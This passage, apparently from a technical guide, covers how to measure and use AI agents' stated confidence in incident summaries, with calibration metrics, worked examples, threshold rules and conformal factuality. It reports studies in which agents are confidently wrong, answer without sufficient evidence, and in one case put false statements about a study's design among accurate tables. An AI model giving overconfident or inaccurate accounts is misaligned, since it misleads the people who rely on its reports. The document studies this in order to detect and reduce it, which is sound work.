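The penalty for a score of 0.9 is 0.11 if the sentence is true and 2.30 if it is false. A model minimizes its average penalty by giving 0.9 to the kind of sentence that is true 90% of the time. A second version of LoVeC learns from pairs of identical texts, one with accurate scores and one with random wrong scores.

The main baseline was LUQ, which measures how well repeated answers agree with each sentence. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to give a better P(True). They trained LoVeC on material about topics from real user conversations and tested it on further topics of this kind, on biographies and on a set of mixed subjects. The calibration errors for Llama 3 8B, when it scored a fixed text, were:

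| Test set | LUQ | Fine-tuned P(True) | LoVeC with rewards | LoVeC with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics from conversations | 0.215 | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Biographies | 0.295 | 0.217 | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Mixed subjects | 0.232 | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.017 |

LoVeC also ran about 20 times faster than LUQ in a test with another model, because it needs only one pass over the text. It is better calibrated than LUQ partly because it was trained on labelled examples, which LUQ doesn't use. LoVeC still did much better than the fine-tuned P(True), which is a fairer comparison.

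On topics from conversations, an untrained Llama that wrote its confidence as a number had a calibration error of only 0.060, but its scores were almost unrelated to sentence accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Both versions of LoVeC reached about 0.6, so the main gain on that test set was in ranking sentences by accuracy.

A team can use LoVeC only if it can change the model's weights, which rules out many commercial models. LoVeC also gives each sentence a single score, so a false detail in a long sentence gets the same score as the true parts. The training rewards the model for giving false sentences low scores but doesn't penalise it for writing them, so somebody still has to decide what to do with those sentences.

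### Scoring short claims separately

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, combine several of these methods without training the model. Their system splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words, scores each one and corrects the scores against earlier answers with known outcomes. The score for a claim is

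α × agreement between samples + (1 − α) × verification score,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The verification score comes from the token probabilities or from the model's own statement of how sure it is.

The researchers used TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They compared the system with token probabilities for the whole answer, both raw and after temperature scaling, a correction that adjusts all of a model's scores with one fitted parameter. Some of the calibration errors were:

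| Model and questions | Claim-level system | Raw token probabilities | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.126 | 0.310 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.412 | 0.277 | 0.118 |

The paper claims an improvement over the raw probabilities on TriviaQA for every model, but its results for Mistral and Llama contradict this. The impressive figure for GPT-4o also calls for caution, because it was obtained with α = 1, so the score consisted entirely of agreement between samples. The system gave the right answer a higher score than the wrong one in only 62% of pairs, compared with 77% for raw token probabilities. Because trivia answers are short, the test also provides little evidence about long texts that mix true and false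 claims.

The failure on TruthfulQA matters for incidents because a request for a summary can also contain a false assumption. For example, a model asked "When did the team notify customers?" may answer with C6 and high confidence even if nobody notified them. On TruthfulQA, a method in which one model cross-examines another reduced GPT-4o's calibration error to 0.112, but with Mistral the error was 0.997, close to the worst possible value. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such cases need outside evidence or active checking as well as a confidence score.

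### Words of probability

Many summaries express confidence in words, but people disagree about what the words mean. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that his colleagues had agreed to call an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Intelligence agencies now use fixed scales. The US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns these ranges:

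| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the 0.90 for C3 means "very likely". The more careful estimate of 0.4 means "unlikely", even if the pool is more likely than any other cause, so the number is clearer than the word when a team compares several causes. A summary should name its scale or print the range, because other organisations define the words differently. British intelligence uses "likely" for 55–75%, while the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses it for anything above 66%.

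Readers can misunderstand probability words even when those words have been defined. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. People generally gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the IPCC's definitions.

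In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models what probability another person's uncertain statement expressed. Most of the models read the words roughly as people did, but their answers depended more than people's on whether the statement was true. The study did not test how consistently models write such words. Abbasli and colleagues let some models choose from 14 levels of certainty and had software convert the choice to a number. For a summary, the opposite order is safer. The system obtains a number first, then fixed code selects the word and prints the range, so the same number always produces the same word.

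### Confidence in a claim and reliability of its source

A claim's probability can differ from the reliability of the source cited for it. The monitoring system behind R1 may be very reliable, but it provides no evidence about double charges. The customer who wrote R7 may have mistaken a temporary hold on a card for a second payment, but the ticket makes a double charge more likely.

Bayes' rule shows how much more likely. Suppose that 10% of similar outages cause a double charge. A customer reports one in 80% of the outages where it happened and, by mistake, in 5% of those where it didn't. After such a report, the probability of a real double charge is

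(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64.

The 80% and the 5% describe the source's reliability, and the 0.64 is the confidence in the claim. The inputs are invented, and a team would have to estimate its own from past incidents.

Intelligence reports keep the two judgments separate. A NATO grading system gives the source a letter from A to F and the information a number from 1 to 6. The US directive uses "likely" and similar words for the event, and "high confidence" or "low confidence" for the basis of the judgment, including the quality of its sources. It forbids analysts from putting both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. In an incident summary, where confidence means a probability, a field called "evidence" avoids the clash:

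| Claim | Probability that it is true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one customer was charged twice | Likely (55–80%) | One customer's ticket (R7). A search of the payment log timed out (R6). |
| The deployment exhausted the connection pool | About 40% | One engineer's suspicion (R3) and the timing of the release (R1, R2). No measurements of the pool. |

The evidence field also shows what could change the estimate. A completed search of the payment log could move the first probability close to 0 or 1, but more tickets from customers who saw a temporary hold would hardly change it.

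## Measuring whether stated confidence matches reliability

To find out whether an agent's 0.90 can be taken at face value, a team has to collect many claims marked 0.90 and count how many are right. The test has seven steps:

1. Fix the event that the confidence refers to, such as "a full investigation would find this claim true".
2. Sample incidents at random and keep every claim from each one.
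3. Obtain a reference label for each claim from someone who can't see its stated confidence.
4. Group the claims by stated confidence.
5. Plot the share of right claims in each group against the stated confidence.
6. Calculate the scores.
7. Put an interval around each result.

Whether an agent is well calibrated can depend on which event its confidence refers to. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents at Meta. The agent found the exact root cause in 45% of the scored cases and a useful causal direction in 60%. If it had stated 60% confidence in every case, it would have been perfectly calibrated about the direction but overconfident about the exact cause by 15 percentage points.

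In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) describe their research agent's confidence as a sign of how well the evidence supports a conclusion, not as a direct estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Their calibration test nevertheless compares that confidence with correctness.

The sample should come from all incidents in a period, because people tend to remember the severe ones and those where the summary failed. The system should store each stated confidence before anyone knows the outcome. The team needs a new sample after any change to the model or the prompt.

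### Labels when the truth comes late or never

The investigation of the payment incident settled C3, C5 and C6 within days, but other claims take months to settle. A team can set a cutoff in advance, for example 90 days after each incident, and label every claim using the best evidence available then. Without a fixed date, people may stop investigating as soon as the evidence agrees with the summary.

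The postmortem is the obvious source of labels, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that it often mixes evidence from the time of the incident with conclusions reached later. Later evidence helps a labeller judge whether a claim is true, but it causes errors in judging whether the cited records support the claim, because someone who has read the final report may accept C3 even though R3 contains only a suspicion. Labellers judging support should see only the cited records as they stood when the agent wrote the claim.

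A postmortem can also repeat errors from the summary it is used to check. If an engineer starts from the agent's draft and leaves a false sentence in it, a labeller who relies on the postmortem will mark that sentence as true. Each label should therefore point to evidence that doesn't come from the summary.

A second search that returns no results is not enough to mark C5 as true. According to Ghosh and colleagues, an empty result counts only if the search had a valid target, time range, permissions and result status.

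A model can produce the labels, but the team has to decide in advance what counts as correct. For PACE-LM, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each diagnosis for similarity 512 times on a scale from 1 to 3, then averaged the ratings. They counted an average of 2.3 or more as correct because that threshold gave the best agreement with a separate set of human labels. A higher threshold would have made the same confidence scores look less justified.

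When a model checks claims, people also need to check the labels it assigns. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for 100 claims about 20 people, with a confidence for each. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia, without seeing the confidences, and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 and changed 15 of the labels, leaving five false claims.

The Wikipedia text didn't settle another 12 claims. Of the remaining 88, 94% were right and the model's average confidence was 91%, so it looked slightly underconfident. If all 12 unsettled claims were false, only 83% of the 100 would be right, and the model would look overconfident unless its confidence in those 12 was very low.

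Scoring only the resolved claims in an incident summary will usually make the summary look more reliable than it is. A team can check the time of a deployment in a log within minutes, but the cause of an outage may still be unknown after the logs expire, and causes are harder to get right. If a team investigates only disputed claims, however, false claims will be overrepresented among the resolved ones, which can make the summary look less reliable than it is.

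The team can measure how much the unresolved claims affect the result by counting them all as false and then all as true. It can also investigate a random sample of them more thoroughly. The sample should be random because the claims that take the least work to investigate are probably also the easiest for the agent to get right.

### Scoring 200 claims

Suppose a team has labelled 200 claims from an agent that uses only three confidence values. The numbers are invented:

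| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 102 | 85% | 10 points |
| 0.80 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 60% | None |
| Average 0.86 | 200 | 155 | 77.5% | 8.5 points |

A reliability diagram plots these groups, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share of correct claims up the side. A perfectly calibrated agent's points would all lie on the diagonal. In this set, the point for 0.60 is on the diagonal and the other two are 10 percentage points below it, which indicates overconfidence. The diagram should also show the number of claims in each group, because a point based on 30 claims can be far from the diagonal by chance.

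The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size. Let n be the number of claims in a group, c their stated confidence, p the share that are right, and N the number of claims in total. Then

ECE = sum over groups of (n/N) × |c − p|

= 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.085.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a group of claims that is 10 points too cautious adds as much to the error as a group of the same size that is 10 points too confident. A published ECE should therefore come with the average confidence and the share of claims that were correct.

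The Brier score can be calculated without grouping the claims. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. At a confidence of 0.95, a right claim adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total for the 200 claims is 34.7, and the 18 wrong claims at 0.95 account for almost half of it. Dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.1735.

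The Brier score has three parts. With q for the overall share of right claims, 0.775,

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability = sum of (n/N) × (c − p)² = 0.0085,
- resolution = sum of (n/N) × (p − q)² = 0.0094,
- uncertainty = q × (1 − q) = 0.1744.

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is high when some groups are right much more often than others. Uncertainty depends only on the fraction of claims that are right. The three parts add up exactly only if all claims in a group have the same stated confidence, so the sum is approximate when groups cover a wide range of confidence.

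Discrimination needs its own measure. The usual one, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The 155 right and 45 wrong claims form 6,975 pairs. The right claim has the higher confidence in 3,174 of them, and 2,577 are ties, so

AUROC = (3,174 + 2,577/2) / 6,975 = 0.64.

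It is useful to compare the agent's confidence with two alternatives. One corrects each value to the observed share, and the other gives every claim the overall average:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.085 | 0.1735 | 0.64 |
| Corrected: 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 | 0 | 0.1650 | 0.64 |
| 0.775 for every claim | 0 | 0.1744 | 0.50 |

The agent's stated confidence gets a Brier score hardly better than it would get by stating the same confidence every time. The corrected values score better, but a correction used in practice has to be fitted on some incidents and tested on others, or it will look better than it is.

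Brier scores are hard to compare between agents that differ in accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models' stated confidence predicts whether they are right, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Claude answered 76.0% of the questions correctly and Gemini 82.7%. If each had given its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, their scores would have been 0.182 and 0.143. Varying its confidence between questions therefore improved Claude's score by about twice as much as Gemini's, and Gemini matched Claude mainly by being right more often.

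### Scoring the payment incident

The same arithmetic works for the six claims in the payment summary, whether the event is truth or support:

| Claim | Confidence | True? | Squared error for truth | Supported? | Squared error for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.0001 | Yes | 0.0001 |
| C2 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.0001 | Yes | 0.0001 |
| C3 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.0100 | No | 0.8100 |
| C4 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 | Yes | 0.0025 |
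| C5 | 0.90 | No | 0.8100 | No | 0.8100 |
| C6 | 0.80 | No | 0.6400 | No | 0.6400 |
| Brier score | | | 0.244 | | 0.377 |

Four of the six claims are true, so stating 0.67 for each would give a Brier score of 0.222. Three are supported, so stating 0.50 for each would give 0.25. The agent's stated confidence scores worse than the constant in both cases.

Its confidence values are too high, but they rank the claims well. The only flaw in the ranking for truth is the tie between C3 and C5, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. Every supported claim has higher confidence than every unsupported one, so the AUROC for support is 1.

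Six claims are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to support conclusions about the agent. If C5 had been true, the Brier score for truth would have been 0.110, better than the 0.139 for the constant, and the agent's confidence would have looked useful.

### Why claims from one incident are not independent

Claims from the same incident tend to be right or wrong together, because they can depend on the same misread record, fast clock or poor logs. A hundred claims from one incident therefore provide much less evidence about the agent than one claim from each of a hundred incidents.

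The ordinary 95% interval for a share p of n independent claims is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the 120 claims at 0.95, of which 85% were right, it runs from 79% to 91%. Now suppose that these claims came from 20 incidents, six from each. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two claims from the same incident, and m the number of claims per incident. The effective number of claims is

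n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.3, an assumption for this example, it is 120/(1 + 5 × 0.3) = 48. The interval widens to 75–95%.

The wider interval just reaches the stated 95%, so the evidence of overconfidence in this group is weaker than it first seemed. However, the simple formula is inaccurate for shares near 100%. The Wilson interval, which handles such shares better, runs from about 72% to 92%. This is below the stated 95%, so some evidence of overconfidence remains.

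Adding more claims from the same incidents would help only a little. When ρ is 0.3, the claims from 20 incidents are equivalent to at most about 67 independent claims, however long the summaries are. To narrow the interval around 85% to five points on either side, the team would need about 490 claims from 82 incidents.

In a real sample, summaries differ in length and the correlation isn't known in advance, so the team can resample instead of using the formula. A program draws 20 incidents at random from the 20 in the sample, allowing repeats, and keeps all the claims from each one drawn. It recalculates the score, then repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval. Drawing single claims instead of whole incidents would make the interval too narrow. Repeated runs of an agent on the same incident should also be drawn together, because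 they share that incident's difficulties.

### How the measures can mislead

**Constant confidence.** Correcting for overconfidence can give results like those of the constant 0.775 in the comparison above, with a low ECE but little discrimination. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, a study of coding agents, GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work with an ECE of 0.42. The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, and the ECE fell to 0.01. The scaling didn't change how the tasks were ranked, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The corrected confidence must therefore have been close to the agent's 35% success rate for most tasks, whether the work was good or bad.

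Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *DualStake*. They tested ways to calibrate a small search agent on eight sets of questions. Temperature scaling had a lower average ECE than their own training method, 0.151 against 0.178. But its AUROC was barely better than guessing, at 0.538 against 0.712 for their method, and its Brier score of 0.249 is almost exactly what an agent would get by always stating 0.50. A comparison based on ECE alone would have favoured the method whose stated confidence was less useful.

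The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how claims are grouped by confidence. Suppose an agent marks 100 claims at 0.90, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.80, of which 90 are right. With one group for everything from 0.75 to 1, the average confidence and the share of right claims are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With a separate group for each value, the ECE is 0.10. The agent also gives higher confidence to the less reliable claims.

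The choice between ordinary groups and a smoothed version of the ECE can change which method looks best. Abbasli and colleagues scored two claim-level methods both ways for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions. Their own method had the lower error with ordinary groups, 0.200 against 0.242, but the higher error with smoothing, 0.139 against 0.127.

Very narrow groups cause a different problem. They contain few claims, so they deviate from the diagonal by chance, and ECE counts every deviation as error. Even a perfectly calibrated agent with groups of 120, 50 and 30 independent claims would have an ECE of about 0.03 on average. The team should choose the groups before seeing the results, publish their sizes and report the Brier score as well.

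**Errors in the labels.** Wrong labels do the most harm at high confidence. Suppose an agent is right about 95% of the claims it marks 0.95, and a judge passes 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The judge will pass 87.5% of the claims marked 0.95, so the agent will look 7.5 points overconfident. The correction for judge errors described earlier works for each confidence group if the judge's error rates are the same in all of them. If the judge shares the agent's mistakes, it will count false claims made with high confidence as right, and the agent will look more reliable than it is.

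Exact matching also marks some correct answers wrong. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, it rejected "James Hazell" because the answer key had "Hazell". After the researchers corrected such labels and removed one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* notes that the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct can substantially change how methods rank.

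**Scoring easy and hard claims together can hide overconfidence about the hard ones.** Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.85 for each of 200 claims, of which 100 are times copied from logs and 100 are causes. All the times and 70 of the causes are right. Overall, 85% of the claims are right, so calibration looks perfect, but the agent is 15 points too confident about causes, where a mistake is most likely to mislead. Combining claim types can also inflate the AUROC. If the agent instead states 0.95 for the times and 95 are right, and 0.60 for the causes and 60 are right, the AUROC is 0.75 overall. Within each type it is only 0.50, because every claim of that type gets the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. A team should score times, causes, impact and claims of absence separately.

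Models may not lower their confidence enough for hard questions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B with a reward for both correct answers and a low Brier score. The training reduced ECE but didn't improve AUROC. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Before the training, fewer than 5% of the model's answers had a confidence below 0.5, so during training it had few chances to learn when low confidence was appropriate.

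**Claims left out.** An agent may omit claims it is unsure of, and the test then covers only the rest. If the agent in the 200-claim example had dropped its 30 claims at 0.60, its Brier score would have improved from 0.1735 to 0.162, although the other claims were unchanged. Its ECE would have worsened from 0.085 to 0.10, because the claims it dropped were the well-calibrated ones. To avoid this, the team can ask the agent the same questions after every incident, such as "Was any customer charged twice?", and have it give a probability for each, whether or not the summary mentions it.

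Test designers can also leave out cases where the model has low confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled. The experiment includes no conjectures that the model thought it would probably fail to settle, so it can't show whether the model was also wrong about those.

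### Current results for models and agents

A limited search found no published study that measures calibration on incident summaries. The closest work is the 2023 study of PACE-LM, which covers only one claim per incident, the root cause. When Zhang and colleagues spread GPT-4's ratings of the diagnoses evenly over the scale from 0 to 1, without fitting them to past incidents, the expected calibration error was between 0.261 and 0.459 across five sets of diagnoses. Their full method reduced it to less than 0.09. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the size of the reduction is a good reason to fit confidence to an organisation's own past incidents.

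A newer test has agents search a collection of documents and name their sources, as an incident agent would. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, wrote 41 questions about an invented set of financial records, including credit memos, committee minutes and market notices. Each agent could search and read the files and had to return a short answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of evidence files. Sánchez ran each question three times with only the relevant files available, and three times with the full collection. He published detailed results for the model with the least varied confidence, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the one with the most informative confidence, Anthropic's Fable 5. The ECE in the last column follows from his four confidence groups:

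| Model | Files available | Average confidence in answers at 90 or above | Share of those right | ECE for all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full collection | 98.4% | 81.4% | 0.19 |
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 94.5% | 94.8% | 0.05 |
| Fable 5 | Full collection | 93.5% | 88.9% | 0.10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was about 16 to 17 points overconfident in this top group, and Fable 5 was between 0 and 5. Fable was less reliable further down the scale. It gave 46 answers a confidence between 80 and 89, and only 65% of them were right.

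The overall gap for GPT-5.6 Sol combines very different results on easy and hard questions. With only the relevant files available, it gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90. It was right every time on questions that Sánchez designed to need two linked look-ups, but only 67% of the time on those designed to need five. It was therefore at least 23 points overconfident on the hardest questions. A summary that links a customer's complaint to a release through several systems involves a similar chain of look-ups.

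The three runs of each question are not independent, but even if they counted as one, the interval around GPT-5.6 Sol's 82.9% would run from about 71% to 94%, still below its stated 98.5%. The grading program is a greater concern because it often rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models that Sánchez tested on the full collection, 72% of the answers marked wrong that included a confidence rating had a rating of 80 or more. After a provisional regrading, this fell to about 50%. Some of the measured overconfidence therefore probably comes from grading errors, and the exact gaps are uncertain. Sánchez is also the only author, works at a company, and reviewed the disputed answers himself, although he did not see which model had written them.

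The questions called for short answers, and a longer text may mix reliable and unreliable claims. Sánchez gives one example from working on the paper with help from Fable 5. The model presented accurate tables from the results and three false statements about the study's design in the same confident tone. This is a single case, but an incident summary could easily combine correct times with an invented explanation in the same way.

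Coding agents have been more overconfident than either of these models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, three models' estimates of success after reviewing finished work were 34 to 55 points too high. These estimates had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, so they barely separated successes from failures. Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Confidence usually fell during the work, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, when its actual success rate was 27%. A drop in an agent's confidence partway through an investigation may therefore be a poor guide to whether it is going wrong.

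Training for correct answers alone does not make an agent's stated confidence match its reliability. Xu and colleagues tested a small search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, which had an average ECE of 0.633 before training. Rewarding it for correct answers raised its accuracy from 14% to 37% but lowered its ECE only to 0.518. A reward that also depended on confidence lowered the ECE to 0.178 with no loss of accuracy. These results come from a small model answering short questions, so they are weak evidence of how large the error is in a frontier model.

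Some frontier models do much better on the questions in *ConfidenceBench*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069, and GPT-5 in its standard setting had 0.067. The human tester had the lowest ECE. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, and its Brier score of 0.367 was far worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Switching to a cheaper model can therefore make the confidence stated in a summary useless, even if the prompt stays the same.

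A model with low calibration error may still discriminate poorly between its correct and incorrect claims. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured confidence in the individual claims of mathematical solutions, with GPT-5 as the judge. The frontier models had better calibration and Brier scores than a small model trained to express doubt, but their accuracy was nearly independent of their stated confidence. A model can produce this result if most of its claims are correct and it states high confidence in all of them.

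The biographies by Meyer and colleagues provide a small result for longer factual text. DeepSeek Flash gave its true claims an average confidence of 92% and its false claims 83%, with an AUROC of 0.88. Only five claims were false, so the true AUROC could be very different. One of the five had a confidence of at least 90%.

Yuan and colleagues consider direct calibration of long research reports largely infeasible, because open questions have no definitive reference answers. They tested confidence on separate search questions, where GPT-4o had a normalised expected calibration error of 0.39 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.36. Incident summaries are easier to test because many of their claims concern times, versions, actions and affected customers, which a later investigation can settle. An organisation with enough closed incidents could therefore run the test on its own records.

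## Deciding what to publish, what to send to a person and what to leave open

Once each claim has a support verdict and a tested confidence, the team can decide what to do with it before the summary goes out. A confidence threshold alone would be a poor rule. If the team published every claim in the payment summary marked 0.90 or higher, it would leave out only C6. It would still publish C5, "No customer was charged twice", which is false, and C3, which no record established at the time. The support check stops C3, C5 and C6.

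Support alone isn't enough either, because a supported claim can still be false if its record is wrong. Confidence can help here, provided it takes the reliability of the record into account. The support check should come first, since no confidence value can make up for a missing source:

| Support check | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, and no record contradicts it | At or above the threshold | Publish |
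| Supported, and no record contradicts it | Below the threshold | Send to a reviewer |
| The records support only a weaker claim | Any | Reword, then check again |
| A record contradicts it, or the judge is uncertain | Any | Send to a reviewer |
| No record settles the question | Any | State as unresolved |

For the payment incident, the two rules give these decisions:

| Claim | Threshold of 0.90 alone | Support check, then threshold |
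|---|---|---|
| C1, C2, C4 | Publish | Publish |
| C3 | Publish | Reword as an engineer's suspicion |
| C5 | Publish | Send to a reviewer, because R7 contradicts it |
| C6 | Leave out | State as unresolved |

The check for contradictions covers all the stored records, not only the cited ones. If the summary has to go out before the reviewer can repeat the query in R6, it should use the earlier rewrite of C5, which leaves the question open.

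### How costs set the threshold

Publishing only the claims above a threshold is called selective publication. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but also withholds more correct claims. The 200 invented claims used earlier to measure calibration show the trade-off:

| Publish claims marked | Published | Wrong | Share wrong | Right claims withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or higher | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 0 |
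| 0.80 or higher | 170 | 33 | 19.4% | 18 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 18 | 15.0% | 53 |

Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest avoids 27 errors but also withholds 53 correct claims. No threshold brings the share of wrong claims below 15%, because this agent's confidence poorly distinguishes correct claims from wrong ones.

The right threshold depends on what an error costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is right, L the cost of publishing it if it is wrong, and R the cost of having a person review it. If the reviewer catches every error, publishing without review is cheaper when

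(1 − p) × L < R, or p > 1 − R/L.

If publishing a wrong deployment time is ten times as bad as having to do a review, the confidence threshold for publishing without review is 0.90. If wrongly stating that no customer was charged twice is 500 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.998, so in practice a person should review every such claim.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they miss a share m, the condition becomes

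p > 1 − R / [L × (1 − m)].

If reviewers miss half the errors, the threshold for the deployment time falls from 0.90 to 0.80, because review is less useful. The value of p must be the corrected probability. In the invented data, claims marked 0.95 were right only 85% of the time, so their p is 0.85, which is below a threshold of 0.90.

### Conformal factuality

A team can instead choose the error rate it will tolerate and derive the threshold from past mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a way to do this that works with any model and any score. Applied to incident summaries, it has five steps:

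1. The agent summarises n closed incidents. Software splits each summary into claims and scores every claim, for example by its stated confidence.
2. People label each claim right or wrong.
3. For each incident, the team finds the highest score that any wrong claim received. Keeping only claims above this score would have removed every error from that summary.
4. The team sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate.
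5. In a new summary, the system keeps only the claims that score above this value.

With 19 incidents and an error rate of 10%, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th score is the threshold. If the payment incident were one of the 19, it would contribute 0.90, the score of C5. At a threshold of 0.90, its summary would keep C1, C2 and C4 but lose C3, which is true but has the same score as C5.

The method works because the new incident also has a highest-scoring wrong claim, whose score is unknown. If the new incident resembles the old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the old scores. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every wrong claim. The chance of an error-free summary is therefore at least 90%.

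The guarantee holds only if the 20 incidents are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. It also requires at least 9 incidents for a 10% error rate and 99 for a 1% rate. It applies to the average over many incidents and many possible calibration sets, so a single set can give a worse result. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 examples in half to set and test the threshold, the share of error-free outputs varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. If people label whether claims are supported, the guarantee covers only whether claims are supported, not whether they are true.

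Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, scoring each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers. For short biographies, the filter removed about half the claims and raised the share of outputs without a wrong claim from less than a third to about 80%. For mathematical solutions, it removed only 10% of the claims and raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

A stricter factuality target can remove every claim from a summary, and an empty summary counts as error-free. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measured how often any text remained and whether it still contained enough to answer the question. Both results got worse at strict targets. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that search in several stages.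 For an incident summary, the system should send the removed claims to a reviewer or list the questions they would have answered as unresolved.

The 90% guarantee no longer applies when a new kind of incident occurs, even though the formula still returns a threshold. Suppose all 19 calibration incidents were outages after a release and the next one is a stolen password. The agent may be confidently wrong about which systems the attacker reached, and none of the 19 scores reflects that kind of mistake.

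Chen and colleagues tested a milder mismatch by setting the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to text from smaller open models. The share of error-free outputs could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but far more outputs were empty.

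### Agents that answer before the evidence is sufficient

A release rule matters more if agents tend to answer questions that their evidence doesn't settle. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that measures this tendency in search agents. It rates the evidence after each search for clarity and sufficiency, and counts it as good only if it is both clear and sufficient. People annotated 190 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini then applied the same scheme to 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions.

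| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| The same model with examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Four agents trained by reinforcement learning, on average | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Search-R1, the most cautious of the four | 22.6% | 18.7% |

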